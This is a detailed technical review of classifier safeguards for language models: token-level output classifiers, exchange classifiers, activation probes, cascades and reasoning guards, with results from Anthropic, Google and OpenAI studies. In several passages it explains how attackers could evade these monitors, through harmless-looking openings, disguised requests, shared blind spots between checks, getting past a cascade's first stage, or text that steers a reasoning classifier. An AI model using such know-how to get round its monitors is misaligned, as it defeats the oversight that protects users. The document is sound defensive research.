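Such disguises make the guarded model less capable, which is a drawback for the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 hard science questions under two attacks of this general kind, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The team worries about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

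### Scoring an answer as it is written

An output classifier that scores each token has to judge an answer before it is complete. Sharma and colleagues gave each training answer a single label, y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability p that y is 1. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

L = λ · L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t from 1 to T,

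where p_t is the estimate after token t, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_text is the penalty for predicting the next word badly, which keeps the classifier practising its original task, and λ sets how much that counts.

The system stops as soon as one token's score passes the threshold, so the highest score so far is a better choice for the estimate p_t than the score at token t alone. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores for four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The system stops at the third token, so the lower score at the fourth makes no difference, and the highest score so far stays at 0.7. However, training on the highest score corrects the classifier only at the token where that score occurred, which can make training unstable. The team therefore started with the ordinary scores and gradually switched,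 over the first three quarters of training, to the highest score so far.

A classifier can recognise a harmful answer and still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They took the answers that only the output classifier had blocked and cut each one at the token where the system would have stopped. A language model used as a judge rated 117 of these shortened answers as still harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts. An operator can reduce this risk by holding back a short stretch of text until the classifier has checked it, but this delays the answer.

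The beginning of an answer is also hard to label. Cunningham and colleagues describe two training examples that start with the same harmless text, but only one turns harmful. A classifier trained to predict the final label learns to score the shared text at 0.5, even though it is harmless. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) mark the point in each harmful training answer where the harm begins. Their 0.8-billion-parameter guard model learns to treat tokens before that point as safe and later ones as unsafe.

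This guard stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Suppose five tokens score 0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.85. A simple threshold of 0.70 would stop the answer at the second token, but this rule stops it at the fifth. Waiting for a second high score in a row avoids some false alarms, but in this example it lets the user see three more tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes judging an answer sentence by sentence instead, because verdicts on single tokens are unstable and cause frequent false positives.

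Whatever the stopping rule, a streaming guard can't see how the answer ends. *FreoStream* (2026) blames this for two weaknesses of such guards, which block too much sensitive but harmless text and become less reliable against jailbreaks. The Qwen3Guard family offers a way to measure the cost. As the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains, one version judges complete answers and another judges each token as the guarded model writes it. Lenin and colleagues list average F1 scores for both versions on six collections of answers:

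| Parameters | Judges the complete answer | Judges token by token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 81.3% | 78.8% |
| 4 billion | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| 8 billion | 83.6% | 80.4% |

The smallest guard scored higher on complete answers than the largest did token by token, although the largest has about 13 times as many parameters. The complete-answer and token-by-token versions were also trained differently, and their F1 scores do not compare them at the same false positive rate. Still, the complete-answer version led by 2.5 to 3.1 points at every size, which suggests that access to the whole answer matters at least as much as model size within this range.

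An exchange classifier can also check an unfinished answer. The one that Cunningham and colleagues built first judges the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens, using the prompt as context. The system stores the results of processing the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to process it again for each batch. With a 10,000-token prompt and an answer checked in ten batches, this avoids reprocessing the prompt ten times, or 100,000 tokens in total.

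### Adding one classifier at a time

Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the queries from their contest against four versions of the system to measure how much the input and output classifiers contributed. They judged success by the contest's standard.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
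| Safety training, an input classifier and an output classifier | 0.5% |

The success rate is low even without protection. Sharma and colleagues think this is because contestants often changed the meaning of a question to get past the safeguards, so the model answered a different question.

Safety training cut the share of attacks that succeeded by about 2 percentage points, the input classifier by 12 and the output classifier by 1.5. The output classifier came last, when only 2% of attacks were still succeeding, and it stopped three quarters of those, so these figures don't mean that reading the prompt is eight times as useful as reading the response.

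The comparison did not include a version with only an output classifier, and the published figures allow a wide range of results for one. The input classifier stopped attacks amounting to 12% of all attempts. With the output classifier alone, the attack success rate would be 0.5% if it stopped all of these too, and 12.5% if it stopped none of them. The comparison therefore supports using both classifiers but doesn't show which one is given the more informative text.

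Adding a classifier can also make a system stricter. The prototype's very high refusal rate is for both classifiers together. Some of the fall from 2% to 0.5% may have come with more false positives, and a stricter threshold on the input classifier might have achieved part of the same fall.

### The same classifier with and without the response

Mishra and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of what a classifier is shown, because they tested the same five classifiers on the prompt alone and on the prompt with the response. They had first fine-tuned each classifier on whole exchanges from their collection. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of harmful exchanges a classifier catches and what share of its flags are correct, across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.036,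 the share of exchanges that were harmful.

| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86 million parameters) | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.052 | 0.885 |

Every classifier did better when it was shown the response. The smallest guard of known size, with about an eightieth of WildGuard's parameters, did better with the response than WildGuard did without it. When both were shown the response, the difference between them was too small to be reliable. Llama Guard 3 was clearly better than both, but it is only slightly larger than WildGuard, so size is an unlikely explanation.

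Seeing the response probably helps a classifier less than these figures suggest, because the classifiers were trained on whole exchanges and the team removed the response only for the test. Training on prompts alone might raise the prompt-only scores, especially for Llama Guard 3, which scored close to chance without the response.

Much of the improvement may also come from recognising refusals. Most prompts labelled malicious got a safe answer, and a classifier that reads the answer can detect that the model declined. This prevents many false alarms, but blocking a refusal does little harm in practice. Catching a disguised harmful answer is a different task, and this test hardly measures it because it used a fixed set of single prompts and no attackers who adapted to the classifiers.

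After reading 30% of the response, the five classifiers reached about 85–95% of their score on the full response. This also fits the idea that they were recognising refusals, since the first few words often show whether a model is refusing. An attacker has good reason to make the beginning of an answer look harmless, so a jailbreak may take longer to recognise.

*Do-Not-Answer* (2023) tested a classifier on responses alone, which Mishra and colleagues did not do, though it used the much older Longformer. Adding the user's instruction to the response generally improved Longformer's judgments, particularly about what kind of answer the model had given.

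### Classifiers that ignore the response

A classifier that receives both the prompt and the response may still base its verdict mostly on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues found this in an early version of their guard. They wrote 332 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, in which one answer became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard got a pair right only if it flagged the harmful answer and passed the safe one.

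The guard got 13.9% of the pairs right by flagging only the harmful answer. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe one. Lenin and colleagues conclude that it was judging the prompt. That is mostly right, but a guard that ignored the responses completely would have flagged only the safe answer as often as only the harmful one, so this guard must have used the responses a little. The timing is more convincing evidence that it relied mostly on the prompt, because when it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

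The guard behaved this way because of its training data, in which 97.8% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token. A suspicious prompt therefore predicted the label well, and tracking the answer as it developed would have made the guard only slightly more accurate.

To correct this, the team fine-tuned a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers. Each safe answer was paired with a harmful answer to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful ones started safely. The released guard averages the parameters of the original and the fine-tuned copy. Its average F1 on six collections rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, with no change in the number of parameters or the text it could read. The team had decided what new data to write based on the guard's errors on those same collections, so the improvement on unfamiliar material could be smaller.

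Averaging also undid part of the correction. In an earlier round, an equal average recognised 47.6% of answers that turned harmful partway through, while the corrected copy alone recognised 72.6%. The team preferred the average because the corrected copy had a lower F1 on the six collections, where such answers matter less. A developer worried about jailbreaks that begin harmlessly might prefer the corrected copy.

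This matters for Anthropic's exchange classifier because Cunningham and colleagues didn't train it specially for its new role. They ran an input classifier on the prompt followed by the response and found that this worked well. A test with matched pairs would show how much of the classifier's success comes from the response and how much from the prompt.

### Replacing two classifiers with one

Cunningham and colleagues compared this exchange classifier with the two-classifier system it replaced. The older system used an input classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 and an output classifier built on a smaller internal model. The newer system used one classifier, also built on Claude Haiku 3.5, to judge both the prompt and the exchange as it developed. The team trained both systems on synthetic data about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and set their thresholds to give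 the same refusal rate on WildChat.

Human red-teamers found 0.01871 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the older system and 0.00885 in the newer one. The rate roughly halved, although few attacks succeeded against either system. The newer system also refused about half as much production traffic, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the improvement.

The input and exchange classifiers share one base model, so the model checking prompts stayed the same size, but the model checking answers got larger. A smaller model had judged the answer without the prompt, and the newer system replaced it with a model the size of Haiku that judged the answer with the prompt. The newer system also cost about 50% more to run, which the team attributes to using the larger model on answers. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger output classifiers detect more attacks when given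 only the answer, so some of the improvement could have come from the larger model rather than from adding the prompt.

The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older system and Claude Opus 4 for the newer one. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this should not affect the comparison much, because Sharma and colleagues had shown that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The earlier test supports this, since safety training lowered attack success only from 16% to 14%, while classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

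But that test compared training methods, not models with different abilities. Opus 4 might refuse more attacks by itself, which would make the exchange classifier look better than it is. It might also be better at following disguised requests and answering them in detail, which would make the classifier look worse. The reply makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### An experiment to separate view from size

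Separating the effect of what the output classifier is shown from the effect of its size would take two more systems. In one, a Haiku-sized output classifier would read only the answer, and in the other, the smaller model would read the whole exchange. All four systems would use the same Haiku-sized classifier to check the prompt before the guarded model answers. The table gives hypothetical vulnerability rates, with the older system set at 100 and the newer one at 50.

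| Model that checks the answer | If only view matters | If only size matters | If the prompt helps only a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, answer only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Haiku-sized model, answer only | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Smaller model, whole exchange | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Haiku-sized model, whole exchange | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last column is a real possibility, because a small model may be unable to connect a disguised answer to its prompt. The improvement would then require both the classifier's view and its size, so it couldn't usefully be attributed to just one of them.

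The four systems would need the same guarded model, training examples and false-positive rate on real traffic. The experimenters should assign red-teamers to systems at random and give each system the same amount of testing, so that unusually skilled attackers don't decide the result. They could also run all four systems on one fixed set of attacks, which would be cheaper and show which attacks only an exchange classifier catches. Human testing would still be necessary, because attackers who know the classifier can see the prompt will look for disguises that work anyway.

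## Probes on the guarded model and combinations of several checks

An exchange classifier improves a single check by giving it more text to evaluate. A developer can also run a second check on the same exchange, which helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, is a very different second check and needs almost no extra compute. Anthropic's 2026 production system combines a probe with a separate classifier.

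### Two checks that each miss 5%

Suppose each of two checks misses a share p of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same attacks. With p at 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both checks miss |
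|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two checks' errors nearly triples the share of attacks that gets past both. Greater accuracy can make up for correlated errors, but the improvement has to be large. At a correlation of 0.5, each check would have to miss only 0.5% of attacks, rather than 5%, for the pair to miss 0.25%.

If either of two checks can block an exchange, together they can block more harmless exchanges than either would alone. Suppose each check wrongly blocks 1,000 of 1,000,000 harmless exchanges. Together they block 1,999 if their false positives are independent, about 1,500 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1,000 if they flag the same exchanges. Checks with independent errors therefore stop more attacks but also block more harmless exchanges.

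For a fair comparison with one check, the pair should also block 0.1% of harmless traffic in total. If their false positives are unrelated, each check can block only about 0.05%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, raising the threshold to that level makes each check miss 7.4% of attacks instead of 5%. The pair misses 0.55% if the misses are unrelated and 4.0% if their correlation is 0.5. If both checks missed exactly the same attacks but their false positives were still unrelated, the pair would miss 7.4%, compared with 5% for one check.

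### An attacker who looks for shared blind spots

These averages apply to attacks that nobody designed against the two checks. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack that both checks miss. If every attempt has an independent 0.25% chance of success, the attacker needs 400 attempts on average, compared with 20 against a single check. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 92%. An attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer attempts, because later ones concentrate on whatever both checks handle badly.

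Researchers met this problem in image classification before safety classifiers for chatbots existed. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They combined three published detectors of manipulated images and rejected any image that at least one of them flagged. An attacker who knew all three had to alter images 60% more than with no detectors, but the changes were still too small to notice. Two other combinations, whose designers had chosen the parts to complement each other, also failed against an attacker who knew how they worked.

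One of the three detectors missed 92% to 96% of the images that the team made to fool another detector, so it added almost nothing to the others. The other two missed 18% to 51% of such images, which suggests that a combination could work reasonably well on a fixed set of attacks. But combining the detectors gave little protection once the attacker targeted all three together.

Some later researchers continued to combine weak defences. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that many diverse weak defences can complement each other, although two or three ways of transforming an image are unlikely to stop every kind of attacker. It trains a separate classifier for each transformation and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Running dozens of language models on every exchange would take far too much computation for a chatbot, so extra checks on text need to be light on computation as well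 as different from each other.

The image results may also be too pessimistic for text. He et al. assumed an attacker with full access to the classifier and its defences, whereas people attacking a company's chatbot usually see only whether it answers. They can still search for inputs that all the checks miss, but more slowly.

### How a linear probe works

As the guarded model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of activations. Cunningham and colleagues join the lists from all layers into one long list, x₁, x₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

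z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b,

where the a's are the weights and b is a learned constant. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and b is −0.5. Then z is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5, or 1.5. A standard function, σ, turns this number, called a logit, into a probability. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, 1.5 means about 82%, and −1.5 means about 18%. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant and leaves the guarded model as it was.

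A single token can produce a high logit by accident, so during training the team averages the logits of 16 consecutive tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −3.25, or a probability of about 4%. Without averaging, that one token would give a probability above 99.9% and block the exchange. In use, the system keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, because this requires storing only one number. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in the team's tests. Much longer ones did worse, probably because they average away short harmful passages.

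Because a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly, the team gives some positions more weight than others in the training penalty:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at token t, y is the label, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy penalty that Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier. The second sum runs over all positions s. τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest logits, and the team set it to 1. The table shows the calculation for an exchange with three positions.

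| Averaged logit | Share of the weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.7% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 1.8% | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 97.6% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Weighted total | | 0.18 | 2.08 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the first two positions, where the harm may not have started, add almost nothing to the probe's penalty. If the exchange is harmless, nearly the whole penalty comes from the one high score. This suits a system in which one high score is enough to stop an answer.

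The probe let through the most attacks with neither change, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. These were changes in design, because every version had the same number of weights and used the same activations.

### What a probe costs and what it catches

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how little compute a probe needs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They describe the model as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of these activations does one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 21,000 times as many.

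The dimensions in this example may be wrong. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists 62 layers with 5,376 activations each for the same model, which would raise the number of operations the probe needs to about 667,000. The separate classifier would still need 12,000 times as many.

On the fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than a classifier about a third the size of Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one built on Haiku 4.5. The team had set all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Versions of the probe that used fewer layers did worse. Despite the equal refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

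The team also cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, and probes can fail badly on longer text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts, then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Some of these test prompts had a harmful request next to or among large amounts of code.

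| Check | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Probe with learned token weights and short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

(The weighted error counts false positives on harmless prompts unrelated to security most heavily.)

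The first probe failed because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over a million tokens. The second takes the highest value that a moving average reaches, so it detects the request. But in a long harmless prompt, the moving average is also more likely to reach a high value by chance. The third passes the activations through a small neural network, learns how much weight to give each token, and takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. This makes it nonlinear, but the team estimates that it needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model.

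More suitable training data also solved the problem. Kramár and colleagues trained another probe on long prompts and got a weighted error of 2.4%, but the training cost 22 times as much. In this case, a better design provided most of the benefit of the extra data.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe with short windows missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

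### Whether a probe counts as small

A probe itself has far fewer parameters than any of the separate classifiers. But it uses the results of the guarded model's far larger computation, so its success could also be evidence that size matters.

The size of the guarded model seems to affect how well a probe works, as Wu and Wei's measurements showed. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, which could lead to serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes' average AUROC was 0.887 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.913 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.916 on Llama 3.3 70B. From the smaller Llama model to the larger one, the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 fell by about a quarter. The 27B and 70B models scored almost the same, though they come from different model families.

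A large model's knowledge helps a probe only if the probe can extract it. In Anthropic's test, a fully trained classifier built on Haiku 4.5 slightly outperformed a probe on Sonnet 4, which is from the company's line of larger models. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked Llama 3.3 70B directly whether a conversation was high-stakes. Its answers had an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.916 for the probe on the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did slightly better than the model's answers, at 0.887 against 0.877.

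Probes can also rely on superficial signs. One of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B flagged a harmless message about leaving through emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they tested. These conversations were not jailbreaks, but relying on superficial signs could also make a probe easier to mislead with innocent-sounding words.

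An operator deciding what to run can therefore treat a probe as small, because the guarded model runs anyway, but a researcher asking what makes a check accurate has to count the guarded model too. The evidence from probes undermines the claim that a classifier needs many parameters of its own, but it supports the idea that a good check relies on a capable model. A company with a small guarded model may therefore get less from a probe and have more reason to add a separate classifier.

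### Averaging two different checks

Cunningham and colleagues combine checks by averaging their logits:

z = α · z₁ + (1 − α) · z₂,

where α is the weight of the first check. The system blocks an exchange if the average passes a threshold. A strongly suspicious score from one check can then outweigh a mildly reassuring score from the other, while two moderately suspicious scores can also be enough.

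Averaging works better when the checks make unrelated errors, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that each check misses 5% of attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate. With equal weights, the average would miss the following shares at the same false-positive rate:

| Correlation between the scores | Attacks that the average misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
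| 0.9 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5% |

The correlation is the same for attacks and harmless exchanges. When the scores are unrelated, this is better than the 0.55% for a pair in which either check can block. The exact figures depend heavily on the shape of the bell curve's tails, where real scores may behave differently.

In the team's tests on the fixed set of attacks, the probe averaged with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through fewer attacks than any other combination and did much better than either check alone. Averaging the Haiku classifier with the classifier a third its size brought only a modest improvement, even though that pair takes about a third more compute to run than the Haiku classifier and the probe.

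Cunningham and colleagues explain this by comparing how the checks ranked the jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those from the two separate classifiers. All three learned from the same kind of data, so the team concludes that the probe picks up signals that the classifiers do not.

Lower correlation may not explain the whole advantage, because the probe was also more accurate than the smaller classifier it replaced. A more accurate check would improve the average even if its errors were just as correlated with the Haiku classifier's. Comparing the probe with a second, separately trained Haiku classifier would remove most of this difference in accuracy. The rank correlation also covers all the jailbreak attempts, most of which the checks catch, so it doesn't directly measure whether the checks miss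 the same ones.

The results are probably also slightly too good because the team chose the α for each pair that let through the fewest attacks in the test set, which fits the weights to those attacks. The effect is probably small for the pair of the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. Testing on a separate set of attacks would still be fairer.

McKenzie and colleagues offer independent evidence that probes and language models make different errors. For the conversations where the probe was least certain, they averaged its score with a language model's. Adding a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters improved the results, even though that model alone did worse than the probe. When the same model was given written instructions instead of fine-tuning, the combination did much worse than the probe alone, so a second check can be too inaccurate to help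 even if its errors are independent. No combination beat the best results of Llama 3.3 70B.

### Cascades and the 2026 production system

Averaging two checks on every exchange costs as much as running both. In a cascade, a cheap check reads all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a costlier one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in their earlier work on reusing a model's representations, calculate the cost as

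C = C₁ + f · C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two checks and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. Harmless traffic decides the cost because attacks are so rare.

The first check can be much less precise than one that blocks users, because a false alarm only triggers some extra computation. Under the bell-curve assumption, a check that misses 5% of attacks when it flags 0.1% of harmless traffic would miss less than 0.1% of attacks if it could flag 5.5% of harmless traffic. A probe too inaccurate to block exchanges by itself may therefore work well as a first check.

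A cascade can do better than its second check alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues often saw a slight improvement when they placed a weaker check in front of their strongest classifier, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. Suppose the strong classifier would wrongly block 1,000 harmless exchanges, and the first check forwards 5.5% of harmless traffic to it. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, only about 55 of the 1,000 reach the strong classifier. The operator can then lower the strong classifier's threshold to catch more attacks. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because both checks tend to misjudge the same borderline exchanges.

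In the same study, the best first checks were a probe with a moving average and a copy of the guarded model with one retrained layer. Either one reduced the compute used by the whole system to less than a tenth without a significant loss of performance. The probe was the better choice when compute was limited to less than 5% of what running the strongest classifier on everything would use.

Anthropic later built two cascades. The first ran a classifier about a third the size of Haiku 4.5 on all traffic and passed about 10% to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The first stage uses about 33% of the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on all traffic, and the second uses about 10%. The small classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute, which makes it the obvious part to replace with a probe.

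The production system of January 2026 does this. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a Haiku 4.5 classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score.

The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the larger classifier a weight of 0.45, so the probe counts for slightly more even after the classifier has read the exchange. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. If the classifier gives −4 instead, it is −0.7. With a hypothetical threshold of 0, the system would block the first exchange and allow the second.

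In a month of testing on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Since the probe adds almost no compute, the system uses about 0.055 on the same scale, roughly an eighth of what the first cascade uses. The table compares all four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| System | Runs on all traffic | Runs on suspicious traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
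| Separate input and output classifiers | Haiku 3.5 classifier and a smaller one | Nothing more | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Haiku 3.5 classifier | Nothing more | 150% |
| First cascade | Classifier a third the size of Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 classifier | 27.8% |
| Production system | Linear probe | Haiku 4.5 classifier | 3.5% |

The production system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The newer Haiku classifier and more efficient ways of running it reduce compute by a factor of about three. Checking most traffic with a less compute-intensive method reduces it by a further factor of about 14. Anthropic's summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

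Compute use could be even lower. On the fixed set of attacks, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the compute, so only about 1% of exchanges reached the second stage. In production, Anthropic chose to send more than five times that share to the second stage. The production system refused 0.05% of traffic, slightly more than the first cascade's 0.036%, so a stricter setting could explain part of any difference in robustness between the two.

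In Google's design, Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for the probe's score. The probe allows prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either one alone. At about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every prompt, the combination still had a lower error than Flash. However, the error bars are wide, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

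Both designs have the drawback that an attack reaches the second check only if the first one flags it. Suppose the first check misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives. The cascade then misses 1% plus 5% of the remaining 99%, or almost 6%. Attackers who learn to get past the first check can make that 1% much larger, and improving the second check would not stop them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that their cascades' good results come only from attacks aimed at other systems. Human attackers have since tested the production system and found it harder to break than Anthropic's earlier systems.

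## Classifiers that reason before they decide

The second check in a cascade reads only a small share of traffic, so an operator can use more computation for each decision. The operator can choose a larger model or a reasoning classifier, which writes out intermediate steps before giving its verdict and needs no extra parameters. OpenAI uses reasoning classifiers to review content about biology and self-harm, whereas the Anthropic classifiers described so far give a score directly.

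### What reasoning adds and what it costs

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it reads, however hard the question. Writing down a step and reading it back lets the model do more calculation that can build on that step. This could help with disguised content. If a harmful request is encoded, a reasoning classifier can write out the decoded request and judge that, instead of scoring the encoded text in one pass.

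A classifier with N parameters that reads L tokens and writes R tokens of reasoning performs about 2N(L + R) operations, by the approximation used earlier. With 8 billion parameters, it needs about 8 trillion operations to judge a 500-token exchange without reasoning, and about 12 trillion if it writes 250 tokens of reasoning first. On a 20,000-token exchange, the same reasoning adds only about 1%. Reasoning increases delay more than it increases computation, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time.

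Reasoning also helps a classifier apply a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never sees the policy behind its training labels, so it has to infer the rules from examples, and the developer has to retrain it when the rules change. A reasoning classifier can read the policy alongside the content and work out how the policy applies, though it can still misapply it. *ConsisGuard* (2026) counts a classifier's reasoning as grounded in the policy only if it identifies the risk, cites or paraphrases the right rule and connects that rule to the content. It also warns that an incomplete or ambiguous policy can still lead to errors.

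Reasoning makes it hard to check an answer as the guarded model writes it. A classifier that wrote 250 tokens of reasoning after every token of a 600-token answer would write 150,000 tokens, so in practice it has to check at intervals or wait for the complete answer. Reasoning can also push nearly all scores to zero or one, as in the guard described earlier that lost most of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. It also gives attackers a new target, because the text under review can include arguments or instructions meant to steer the reasoning.

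### A small trained classifier against a larger one that reasons

Sharma and colleagues compared their smaller, trained Haiku classifiers with three Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifiers. One Sonnet classifier had 32 examples in its prompt, and the other two had only written instructions. Of those two, one gave its verdict immediately and the other reasoned first, writing an average of about 233 tokens to judge a prompt and 250 to judge an answer.

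The Haiku classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of the Sonnet versions. They also caused the smallest increase in refusals on 5,000 real conversations and cost the least to run.

In this test, Sonnet was larger and, in one version, reasoned before deciding, while Haiku's only advantage was its training. Training therefore mattered more than size and reasoning combined, at least for these models and a fixed set of attacks. Reasoning may still help a trained classifier, because the team did not test one that reasoned. Comparing the two Sonnet versions without examples comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, but Sharma and colleagues discuss the three Sonnet versions only as a group.

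The test can also be used to estimate the cost of reasoning. In a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The classifiers read about 40 times as many tokens as they wrote in reasoning. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the Sonnet classifiers would add about 89% to the cost of running the guarded model if they didn't reason and about 100% if they did. The Haiku classifiers added 23.7%. Most of the difference came from the size of the classifier model, although reasoning would account for a larger share in short conversations.

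Sharma and colleagues found that, even without reasoning first, classifiers did better when they gave the verdict as the next word of a sentence than when an extra layer produced a score. They suggest that the next-word format makes better use of the model's existing knowledge of language. They used this format for prompts but kept the extra layer for answers, because it made checking every token simpler. They had already given up some accuracy to be able to stop an answer midway, and reasoning would make stopping midway even harder.

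### The same guard with and without reasoning

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to produce both reasoning steps and a verdict. The models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on about 127,500 examples from four public collections. For each example, they gave GPT-4o the text and the correct label and asked it to write the steps that led to that label.

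The team also trained the same starting models on the same collections without reasoning. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts and harmful answers.

| Parameters | Prompts, no reasoning | Prompts, with reasoning | Answers, no reasoning | Answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.7% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| 3 billion | 78.1% | 80.0% | 66.8% | 79.3% |
| 8 billion | 66.1% | 80.4% | 79.8% | 80.0% |

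Reasoning helped in all six comparisons, but the gain ranged from 0.3 to 14.2 points and followed no pattern by size, partly because the guards without reasoning were erratic. The 8-billion-parameter one did worse on prompts than the smallest, and it scored eight points higher when the team trained it on just one of the four collections. The gains shrink to between 0.3 and 7.8 points if we compare each reasoning guard with the better of its two counterparts without reasoning.

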